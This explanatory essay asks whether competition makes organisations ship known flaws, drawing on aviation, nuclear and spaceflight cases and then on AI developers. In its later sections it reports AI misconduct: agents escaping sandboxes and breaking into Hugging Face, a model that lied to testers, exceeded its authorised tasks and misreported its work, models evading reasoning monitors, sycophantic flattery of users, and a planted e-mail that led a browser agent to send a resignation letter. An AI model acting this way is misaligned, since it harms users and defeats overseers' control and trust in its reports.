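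Business Jet Traveler reports that one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator test, while federal guidelines assumed four. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and the committee accepts that no rule required it to. The test gave Boeing evidence of a weakness in an assumption its safety case relied on, though one slow response does not prove that the company expected a crash.

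The clearest known, unresolved flaw in the 737 MAX was less dangerous than MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. An alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, after deliveries had begun, decided that the alert was not necessary for safe flight, and put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020. It kept delivering aircraft and told the FAA only after the first crash. The Indonesian investigators of that crash later listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, because a working alert could have helped mechanics find a faulty sensor. It was not the main cause, and a working alert would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

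Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The decision to keep the planes flying between the two crashes is the hardest to defend, because by then both Boeing and the FAA knew what MCAS could do.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't changed. The agency had already issued instructions to pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. Its reasoning resembles the argument that an AI developer should count only the risk until a flaw is fixed. Fifteen crashes over about thirty years would average one every two years. But the fleet then in service was less than a tenth of its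 expected full size, so on these assumptions the chance of another crash within five months was only about 2%, even without the new instructions.

Two crashes in less than five months, among fewer than 400 aircraft, are more consistent with a much higher risk than with that figure, although the second crash does not prove it wrong, since a 2% event sometimes happens. A regulator that relies on exposure being short needs a reliable estimate of the danger per flight, and the FAA made its estimate soon after Boeing's assumptions about pilots had failed. The House report also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

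### How quickly the repairs came

The table shows how long each danger went uncorrected after a clear warning, and how long the correction took once people had died. For the 737 MAX, the first crash counts as the warning and the second as the fatal accident.

| Case | Late, clear warning | From warning to fatal accident | From fatal accident to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 | Letter on the fire hazard, September 1966 | 4 months | Over 20 months, to the next crewed flight |
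| Soyuz 1 | At least 101 anomalies, April 1967 | 10 days | 18 months, to the next crewed flight |
| DC-10 | Door failure over Windsor, June 1972 | Almost 21 months | 6 to 9 weeks, to the new bulletins |
| 737 MAX | Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Under 5 months | 20 months, to the end of the FAA's grounding order |

How long a repair took mostly depended on how much work it involved. NASA rebuilt a spacecraft and corrected many other faults during the pause, and Boeing had to satisfy regulators who no longer trusted its earlier analysis. The DC-10's door needed far less work, yet it had the longest wait after a warning. A competitor might delay a large repair because it cannot spare the time, but a long delay before a small repair suggests that the people in charge did not think the danger was urgent or did not want to draw attention to it.

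### What these races share, and how companies differ from states

In all four cases, people who could have stopped the flight or the test had heard about a serious danger, though a different one caused the death on Soyuz 1. Past successes also made the danger look smaller. Oxygen-filled cabins had flown safely before, parachutes had passed their drop tests, the damaged DC-10 had landed, and the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. None of these people appears to have expected the accident that followed, so the cases are better evidence of misjudgement under pressure than of a calculated gamble with lives.

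The companies had weaker reasons to gamble than hostile states do. Boeing could lose many orders to Airbus and still sell aircraft, so its enmity, as the earlier models use the term, should have been low. A crash also damages the manufacturer that caused it and may help its rival, whereas the Armstrong model assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. However, the companies endangered passengers who knew nothing about the latches or the software, while the astronauts and cosmonauts were professionals who had accepted the general risk of spaceflight.

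Companies also answer to regulators, who can order a repair even if the manufacturer objects. The DC-10 shows how that protection can fail when the regulator shares the manufacturer's worry about a rival. But an airliner needs permission to fly in many countries, and after the Ethiopian crash, Chinese and European authorities banned the 737 MAX before the FAA did. No outside authority could have grounded Apollo or Soyuz in 1967.

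## Is competition the cause, or would the flaws have been left anyway?

Investigators study accidents like those of the DC-10 and Apollo 1 because something went wrong. They seldom look at companies that had a rival and fixed a known flaw, or at organisations that had no rival and left one unfixed. A collection of disasters therefore cannot show that competition caused organisations to leave flaws unfixed, even if every organisation in it was in a race.

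Managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol made a similar mistake the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. They were discussing whether cold weather would harm the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but they looked only at earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged the seals. Those flights had taken place at joint temperatures from 53 to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later included the flights without damage. It found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with only three cases in 20 flights at 66°F or above.

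To measure the effect of competition, researchers need data on both flawed and sound products, with and without rivals. If, hypothetically, 60% of products with close rivals were sold with a known flaw, compared with 45% of similar products without rivals, competition would explain 15 of every 60 flawed products that have rivals, or a quarter. The makers of the rest would have left the flaw anyway. This calculation assumes that competition never leads a company to fix a flaw, which is not always true of software. It also assumes that the products are otherwise similar, but fields with many competitors are often new, and new technology tends to have more defects whoever makes it.

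### Chernobyl, where no competitor was waiting

The Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine did not compete for customers. Its operators controlled each reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going. In an emergency, they inserted all the rods into the core to stop the reaction.

A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorbing part arrived. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore raise the reactor's power. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

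Engineers observed this effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in April 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a Soviet commission's account of what happened in between. The chief design engineer told the other plants about the effect and promised to change the design, but did not. The start-up teams had also proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully raise until better rods were ready. This required only a new operating rule, but nobody imposed it.

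Many people in the industry apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Almost exactly those conditions occurred during a test on 26 April 1986. The IAEA advisers think the rods probably contributed decisively to the accident, though they are not certain what started the power surge, and the reactor had other serious design faults.

The advisers blame poor attention to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry and a regulator too weak to resist "pressures for production". The Soviet commission found a related motive, protecting the electricity supply, in the design papers for the shutdown system. The designers considered a sudden full shutdown unacceptable where a plant supplied much of a region's electricity, so they planned to reduce power gradually in most emergencies.

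The Cold War may have encouraged the Soviet Union to build reactors quickly. But a limit on how many control rods operators could raise would have given the United States no advantage, so rivalry is a poor explanation for why the Soviet Union didn't adopt one.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

NASA knew about its flaw for longer. A 1977 test showed that pressure made the booster joint open slightly, when the designers had expected it to close. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In a January 1978 memo, his branch warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure".

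The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, came back with one ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. A year later, Marshall formally accepted that the second ring in each joint was not a reliable backup, but the flights continued. In August 1985, managers from Marshall and Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical matter but that it was safe to keep flying.

The original design allowed for no O-ring erosion. Once erosion appeared, managers worked out how much a ring could lose and still seal the joint. At one stage they predicted a worst case of 0.090 inches and believed a ring would still work after losing 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol responded to the damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.

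The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers find something their design did not allow for, study it and decide it is tolerable. Each safe flight then seems to confirm the decision, until they regard the defect as normal. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why warnings about the shuttle had so little force at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less. Others seemed to come from freak conditions unlikely to return. Eventually the damage appeared so often that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

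The safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last one. If each had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 would still have been 38%.

Vaughan attributes the pressure to continue mainly to money and schedules. NASA had to meet deadlines partly to secure its annual funding from Congress. It stopped flights to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not stop for a long study of a problem the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information, so they tended to repeat the teams' conclusion that the shuttle was safe to fly.

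Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. In October 1985 the Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling began a report on the seals with the word "HELP!" He thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the problem, but he later testified that he had not told "the right people". Normalization therefore explains the managers' confidence better than it explains why the engineers' alarm had so little effect.

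NASA did face some competition, since the shuttle and Europe's Ariane rocket both launched commercial satellites. Thiokol also beat three other companies for the booster contract in 1973, mainly on cost, although NASA's evaluators ranked it last for design and development. But it is hard to blame the flaw on the bidding, because the officials who chose Thiokol praised its joint as a feature that increased reliability, and the company changed the seal after winning.

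The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 offers a rough comparison. Insulating foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept that too. By then the Soviet Union was gone and the shuttle no longer carried commercial satellites, yet the investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of this accident and those of Challenger. Vaughan worked on their staff and had published her theory years before, so this was not a fully independent test of it. Still, the Columbia accident suggests that a tight budget and a schedule may be enough to make an organisation gradually accept a known defect, even without a close rival.

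### Scientists racing to publish first

Accidents can show that flaws persist without a rival, but not how often competition makes the problem worse. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, researchers have struggled to measure whether competition for patents or academic credit lowers quality, which limits the usefulness of models of innovation races.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how competition affects the quality of work in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive gives each structure objective quality scores, so researchers can compare rushed work with slower work.

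In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a result before publishing it. More time makes the work better but increases the risk that somebody else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them the most.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose one extra month of work makes a scientist's result 12% more valuable, a second adds 8%, a third 5% and a fourth 3%. If the risk of losing the race is 4% a month, and losing leaves the scientist with nothing, the first three extra months are worth the risk. If the risk is 10% a month, only the first month is.

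As predicted, the structures in the archive that had more scientific potential attracted more competition, took less time to complete and were of lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures deposited since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

Work on the most promising proteins may be of lower quality simply because those proteins are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link between potential and lower quality would have been just as strong among these scientists, but it was weaker. This makes the study much better evidence about cause than any accident report, although difficulty may account for some of the link that remained.

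Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the winners of these races received more attention but not all of the reward, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. In the invented example, a scientist who kept four-fifths of the value after losing would work all four extra months even at a 10% monthly risk of being beaten. Real scientists rush anyway, which suggests that fairly modest rewards for coming first can lower quality.

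However, a poor protein structure rarely endangers anybody, and the researchers who publish it may not know of any particular error in it. The study shows that competition can lead people to stop improving their work too soon, but not that they would knowingly release something dangerous.

### Deadlines without a rival

Regulators can be in a hurry without competing with anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines under deadlines that Congress introduced in the 1990s. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. The initial estimate was that their odds of this were about five times as high, but with a very wide range of uncertainty.

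One test would compare drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and count how many in each group were later withdrawn for safety reasons. The result would be hard to interpret because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so reclassifying even a handful could change it considerably. Difficult applications may also take longest to review, and so end up close to the deadline whatever the reviewers do.

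If deadlines let some unsafe drugs through, the harm comes from haste, and removing a rival would not prevent it. A company without competitors can create the same pressure by promising investors a launch date.

### When a rival speeds up the repair

Software companies often share a flaw because they use the same piece of code. To study how competition affects repairs, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared how long companies took to release a patch, or software repair, depending on how many others had the same flaw. Companies facing competition patched sooner.

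Arora and colleagues found that both direct rivals and companies selling different products with the same flaw affected how quickly a company released its patch. A likely reason is that attackers can learn from the first patch where to look, and customers can see that a repair is possible. A company that waits then leaves its customers more exposed and looks worse than the one that acted.

This evidence concerns flaws in products already on sale. Competition might lead a company to patch faster but also to release a buggier product, and time to patch would capture only the first effect.

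In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) found that a more concentrated web browser market, with fewer or larger competitors, was associated with faster security patching. The association was weaker when one company was too dominant. Browsers are free to users, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from advertising. A company with more users may therefore earn more from keeping them safe, while a very dominant one may worry less about losing them.

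*Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) shows that releasing a flawed product early can also be good for its buyers. In the paper's model, the company that offers customers more value releases a product with more bugs, but its customers can use it sooner and the company invests more in repairing it afterwards.

Suppose a program is worth $10 a month to each customer, a bug costs each customer $2 a month, and fixing it takes five months. A customer who gets the program now and the patch later is $40 better off than one who waits for the fixed version. The company can send the same patch to a thousand customers or a million at little extra cost, so a larger market makes later repair more attractive. An aircraft maker doesn't have this advantage, because mechanics must work on every aircraft.

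A known flaw at release therefore does not always mean that competition has lowered safety. Without a rival, the company in this example might wait five months to release a product with fewer flaws, even though its customers would rather have had it earlier.

### Measuring the effect among AI developers

None of these studies is about AI developers, and the online race experiment had no comparison group without a rival. A study of AI modeled on *Race to the Bottom* would need a measure of how contested each release was before anyone knew how safe the model would be. Epoch AI's index could help because it shows how close behind each developer its rivals were.

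A study of whether competition leads developers to leave flaws unresolved would need the same tests for every model, preferably run by outsiders, because a developer in a hurry may also test less and so report fewer flaws. It would also need to include developers with less reason to release first. Academic groups and public laboratories might qualify, but their models are usually smaller and have fewer users, so differences in safety could have other causes. Comparing one company's releases over time would avoid some of this problem, as long as the study accounted for the models becoming more capable.

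Launch timing could also be misleading. A developer may launch early because its tests went well, and a rival may respond with its own launch. The releases would then look rushed even though the first developer had found no serious flaw. A surprise launch by a rival would be a better test, because it adds pressure without changing the model a developer is about to release.

### When competition helps and when it hurts

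Competition gives a company more reason to fix a flaw when buyers can see it. A published software vulnerability is fairly visible, and customers can compare how quickly companies respond to it. Airline passengers could not inspect the DC-10's door latches, and few people using a website in 2010 could tell whether it was open to SQL injection. When buyers cannot see flaws, companies compete on what buyers notice, such as price, features and launch dates.

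Making a flaw visible is not enough to get it fixed if people are rewarded for other things. The Protein Data Bank gives every structure a quality score, yet scientists still rush the structures that draw the most competition because much of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. AI developers face a similar problem if customers and investors pay more attention to a new model's abilities than to its safety results.

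Buyers also have less reason to demand a repair when the harm falls on somebody else. If the bug in the earlier example cost bystanders $12 a month and customers nothing, customers would still want the program immediately, although it would do more harm than good. More competition would then make matters worse, because the company that served its customers fastest would win. An AI model that helps criminals attack other people's computers creates this kind of harm. But if a model often deletes its own users' files, a rival with a more reliable product should be able to take its customers.

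Early release is easiest to defend when a company can repair the product quickly and the damage in the meantime is small or reversible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users in a day. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall downloaded copies. Promising a later patch is also a weak defense when a flaw has no complete fix, as with prompt injection.

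## What have AI companies done with flaws they knew about?

Most of what outsiders know about flaws in AI systems comes from the companies that built them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety policies, test results and accounts of their own mistakes, sometimes within days of an incident. These documents often show when a company learned of a flaw more precisely than the nuclear or aircraft records do. They are less reliable about motive, because a company gains nothing by writing that it hurried to beat a rival.

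### Browsers open to prompt injection

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser, in October 2025. In agent mode, an AI system reads web pages, clicks and types as the user would. This exposes the system to prompt injection through web pages, e-mails and calendar invitations. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that it had been building defences against such attacks since long before the launch and expected to work on the problem for years. The people who approved Atlas therefore almost certainly knew about the problem.

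Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described several protections at the time. The company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Users could choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without their account credentials, and a Watch Mode helped them stay in control on sensitive sites. The agent also asked for confirmation before steps such as making a purchase or sending an e-mail. Even so, users soon posted examples of successful attacks on social media.

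OpenAI's limits on Atlas are looser than the restrictions David C recommends for agents that read a stranger's text, because OpenAI only advises users to log out when the task allows it. Atlas therefore keeps nearly all its abilities, and users decide how much risk to take.

In December, OpenAI reported that it had trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent and learn from its failures. The model found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found and outsiders had not reported. In one demonstration, a planted e-mail led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, although the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a more resistant agent and released it to all Atlas users. So when OpenAI launched Atlas, it knew that such attacks were possible but had not yet discovered some of the specific strategies.

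It is hard to say how often attacks still succeed. OpenAI gave no rate, and a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. When Anthropic began testing a browser agent in August 2025, it reported that attacks in its own tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. It offered the agent to only 1,000 paying customers at first. Customers can learn far more from these figures than from being told the problem is "unsolved", though the figures describe an early version and a set of attacks that Anthropic chose itself.

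No complete fix was available, so OpenAI's realistic alternative to launching with the flaw was to offer a weaker product. OpenAI acknowledges that browser agents' generality makes them both useful and risky, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, cites experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug". Competition may have influenced the launch, since other companies were already offering browser agents. But OpenAI's account names no rival, and a company without rivals might also have sold a popular product whose remaining risk falls largely on its users. Researchers still had no general defence against prompt injection in 2026.

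### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give high ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

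Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not check for it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

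OpenAI misjudged this flaw more than it knowingly accepted it, because the people who approved the model had heard a vague warning and trusted the numbers instead. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from real use that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI would have lost little by holding the update back, because ChatGPT already had a working version. OpenAI also did not mention any competitor in its account, so this case is better evidence that the company trusted user ratings too much than that it was responding to a race. Competing for users may make a company care more about ratings, but a company without rivals would also want to know what its customers like.

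According to the same account, OpenAI already tested its models for deception and for hallucination, the invention of false statements. It used the results mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch. This standing rule matters more than the single mistake because it allowed the company to measure such a flaw and release the model without making an exception. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

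The Decoder notes news reports from the same month that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company's stated policy was to rely more on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, with periodic checks by experts. It attributed the faster pace to new training methods and did not mention pressure from rivals. Automated tests may find the same flaws in less time, but the GPT-4o update passed such tests even though the experts were uneasy about it. Shorter reviews also make a company's record on known flaws look better than it is, because they leave some flaws undiscovered.

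### Rivals in the rules

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it requires before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical level if it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

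The framework also provides for a rival that releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done so, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it announces the change publicly
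- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to prove it

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less when people can get around it by switching products. If OpenAI's model refuses a dangerous question that a rival's model answers, a determined attacker will use the rival's. That holds if the two models are equally capable and equally easy to obtain. If OpenAI's model is better, weakening its safeguards would give the attacker help that the rival's model can't provide.

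Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The clause would have a more limited effect on a race than the dynamic in the Armstrong model, where two teams keep undercutting each other on safety. A developer that obeys the clause can relax its safeguards only after a rival has done so, and must keep them stronger than the rival's. If several developers adopted it, though, the least careful company would determine how far all the others could relax theirs.

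Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly when that factor is decisive.

Google DeepMind similarly warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could take a Meta model out of that level without any special clause. OpenAI's threshold for High biological capability avoids this because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, which a rival's new release doesn't change.

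### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the danger from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed to pausing if it lacked them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

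Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

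Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year. If it has such a model and no competitor is about to build one, it will wait for strong evidence of safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. If just one competitor finds a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

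Under the first promise, Anthropic resembles the leader in the Armstrong model, who can take only as much care as its lead allows. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where several of the models discussed earlier predict the strongest temptation to cut corners. Anthropic could still choose to wait in that situation. If it goes ahead and its argument depends heavily on the danger from other companies' AI models, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors. It also needs the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

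This is the clearest evidence from any AI company that rivals changed a decision about safety. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to the policy itself, however, the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The decision was about a rule, and no particular model with a known flaw was waiting for release.

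Anthropic may also have had other motives. It writes that fixed lists of required controls had proved too rigid, and any company might regret a strict promise that became harder to keep. But Anthropic has not dropped the competitive reasoning, since version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Around the time of the February change, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. OpenAI tested that claim within six months.

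### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI had known about the general danger for 15 months. In its 2025 framework, it warned that a model with strong cyber skills might bypass sandboxing and monitoring, and that this could undermine its control of every other risk. Nothing published suggests that anyone knew about the particular weakness the agents used, but OpenAI's decision to rely on the sandbox alone still needs explaining.

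One possible reason is the extra computing that monitoring requires. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, so a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks on the same machines. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI designed the system after the incident, but even a much slower alert would have left staff a day to act.

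A company in a race has good reason to save a fifth of its computing power, but there is no evidence that OpenAI went without monitoring for that reason. It may have trusted the sandbox. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, mentioned competitors at a briefing in August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes him on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", but he was giving a reason to strengthen defences quickly, not to leave them out.

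### What OpenAI stopped, and what it kept releasing

OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra. In early August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused the work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and later reports describe several further steps:

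| 2026 | What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models heading for release | Two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| From 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled, with a successor on 17 November |

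In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the August measures. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

The September halt followed another escape, in which a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to reach the live internet. This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's account. Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training its most capable systems, so some work may have stopped for longer.

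OpenAI kept releasing models throughout. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model at the Critical level for cyberattacks until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level and would need stronger safeguards, and within days it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided when it had met it. The quick release does not prove that the safeguards were weak, since OpenAI had been working on them before it decided that Astra was at the Critical level. It released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in late September, at about the time of the 11-day halt.

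Other companies held back too. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after discovering that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In April, Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and it released a version with tighter restrictions in June, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. This was a narrower release in the sense used earlier, delayed by about two months.

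Pausing puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when its rivals pause too. In the adapted race described earlier, two developers facing a moderate risk each do best to copy the other, so both may fix a defect that neither would fix alone. The events of summer 2026 fit that pattern, but they do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic was waiting for the other. Both had recently found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and each had its own reasons to stop, including protecting its reputation and its computers.

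### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best documented case of an AI company refusing to deploy a model with a known flaw. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what it had done. Testers also found that it tried to deceive them, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The model's main selling point was supposed to be that it could work without human help, which is when such faults are most dangerous.

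OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 to avoid releasing the flaw. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on the intended October date. Seven weeks is as long as a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Even so, OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, though this is a single test that OpenAI chose to publicise.

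The decision was also easier for OpenAI than it would be for a company whose only new product had failed its tests, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

GPT-6 Astra also had problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it in a simulated, offline environment without the public version's cyber safeguards. The model developed and tested an unauthorised attack in 38.8% of runs, more than four times as often as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet The Blaze, reports these figures and presents them as a sign of near-evil behaviour. The test doesn't show how often the public version would do the same, but it suggests that OpenAI held the unreleased model to a stricter standard than the one its customers were already using. Jain has said that safety and alignment decisions always involve a trade-off,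 and withdrawing a product costs more than cancelling one.

The successor also came with known flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, gives the test results, and the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse to do. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

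OpenAI measured the flaws, described them publicly and released the models with its strongest safeguards so far. The disclosure gives customers and critics something to check, which the Navy never offered with the W88. But evading monitors is a serious flaw because OpenAI now depends on monitoring, and thezvi argues that the company has no apparent plan to fix it.

The tendency to leave out obstacles also resembles poor reporting to users, one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. OpenAI may still have applied the same standard both times. It compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 could be much more honest than GPT-6.1 and still slightly less honest than GPT-6. Outsiders would need results for all three on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or lowered its standard.

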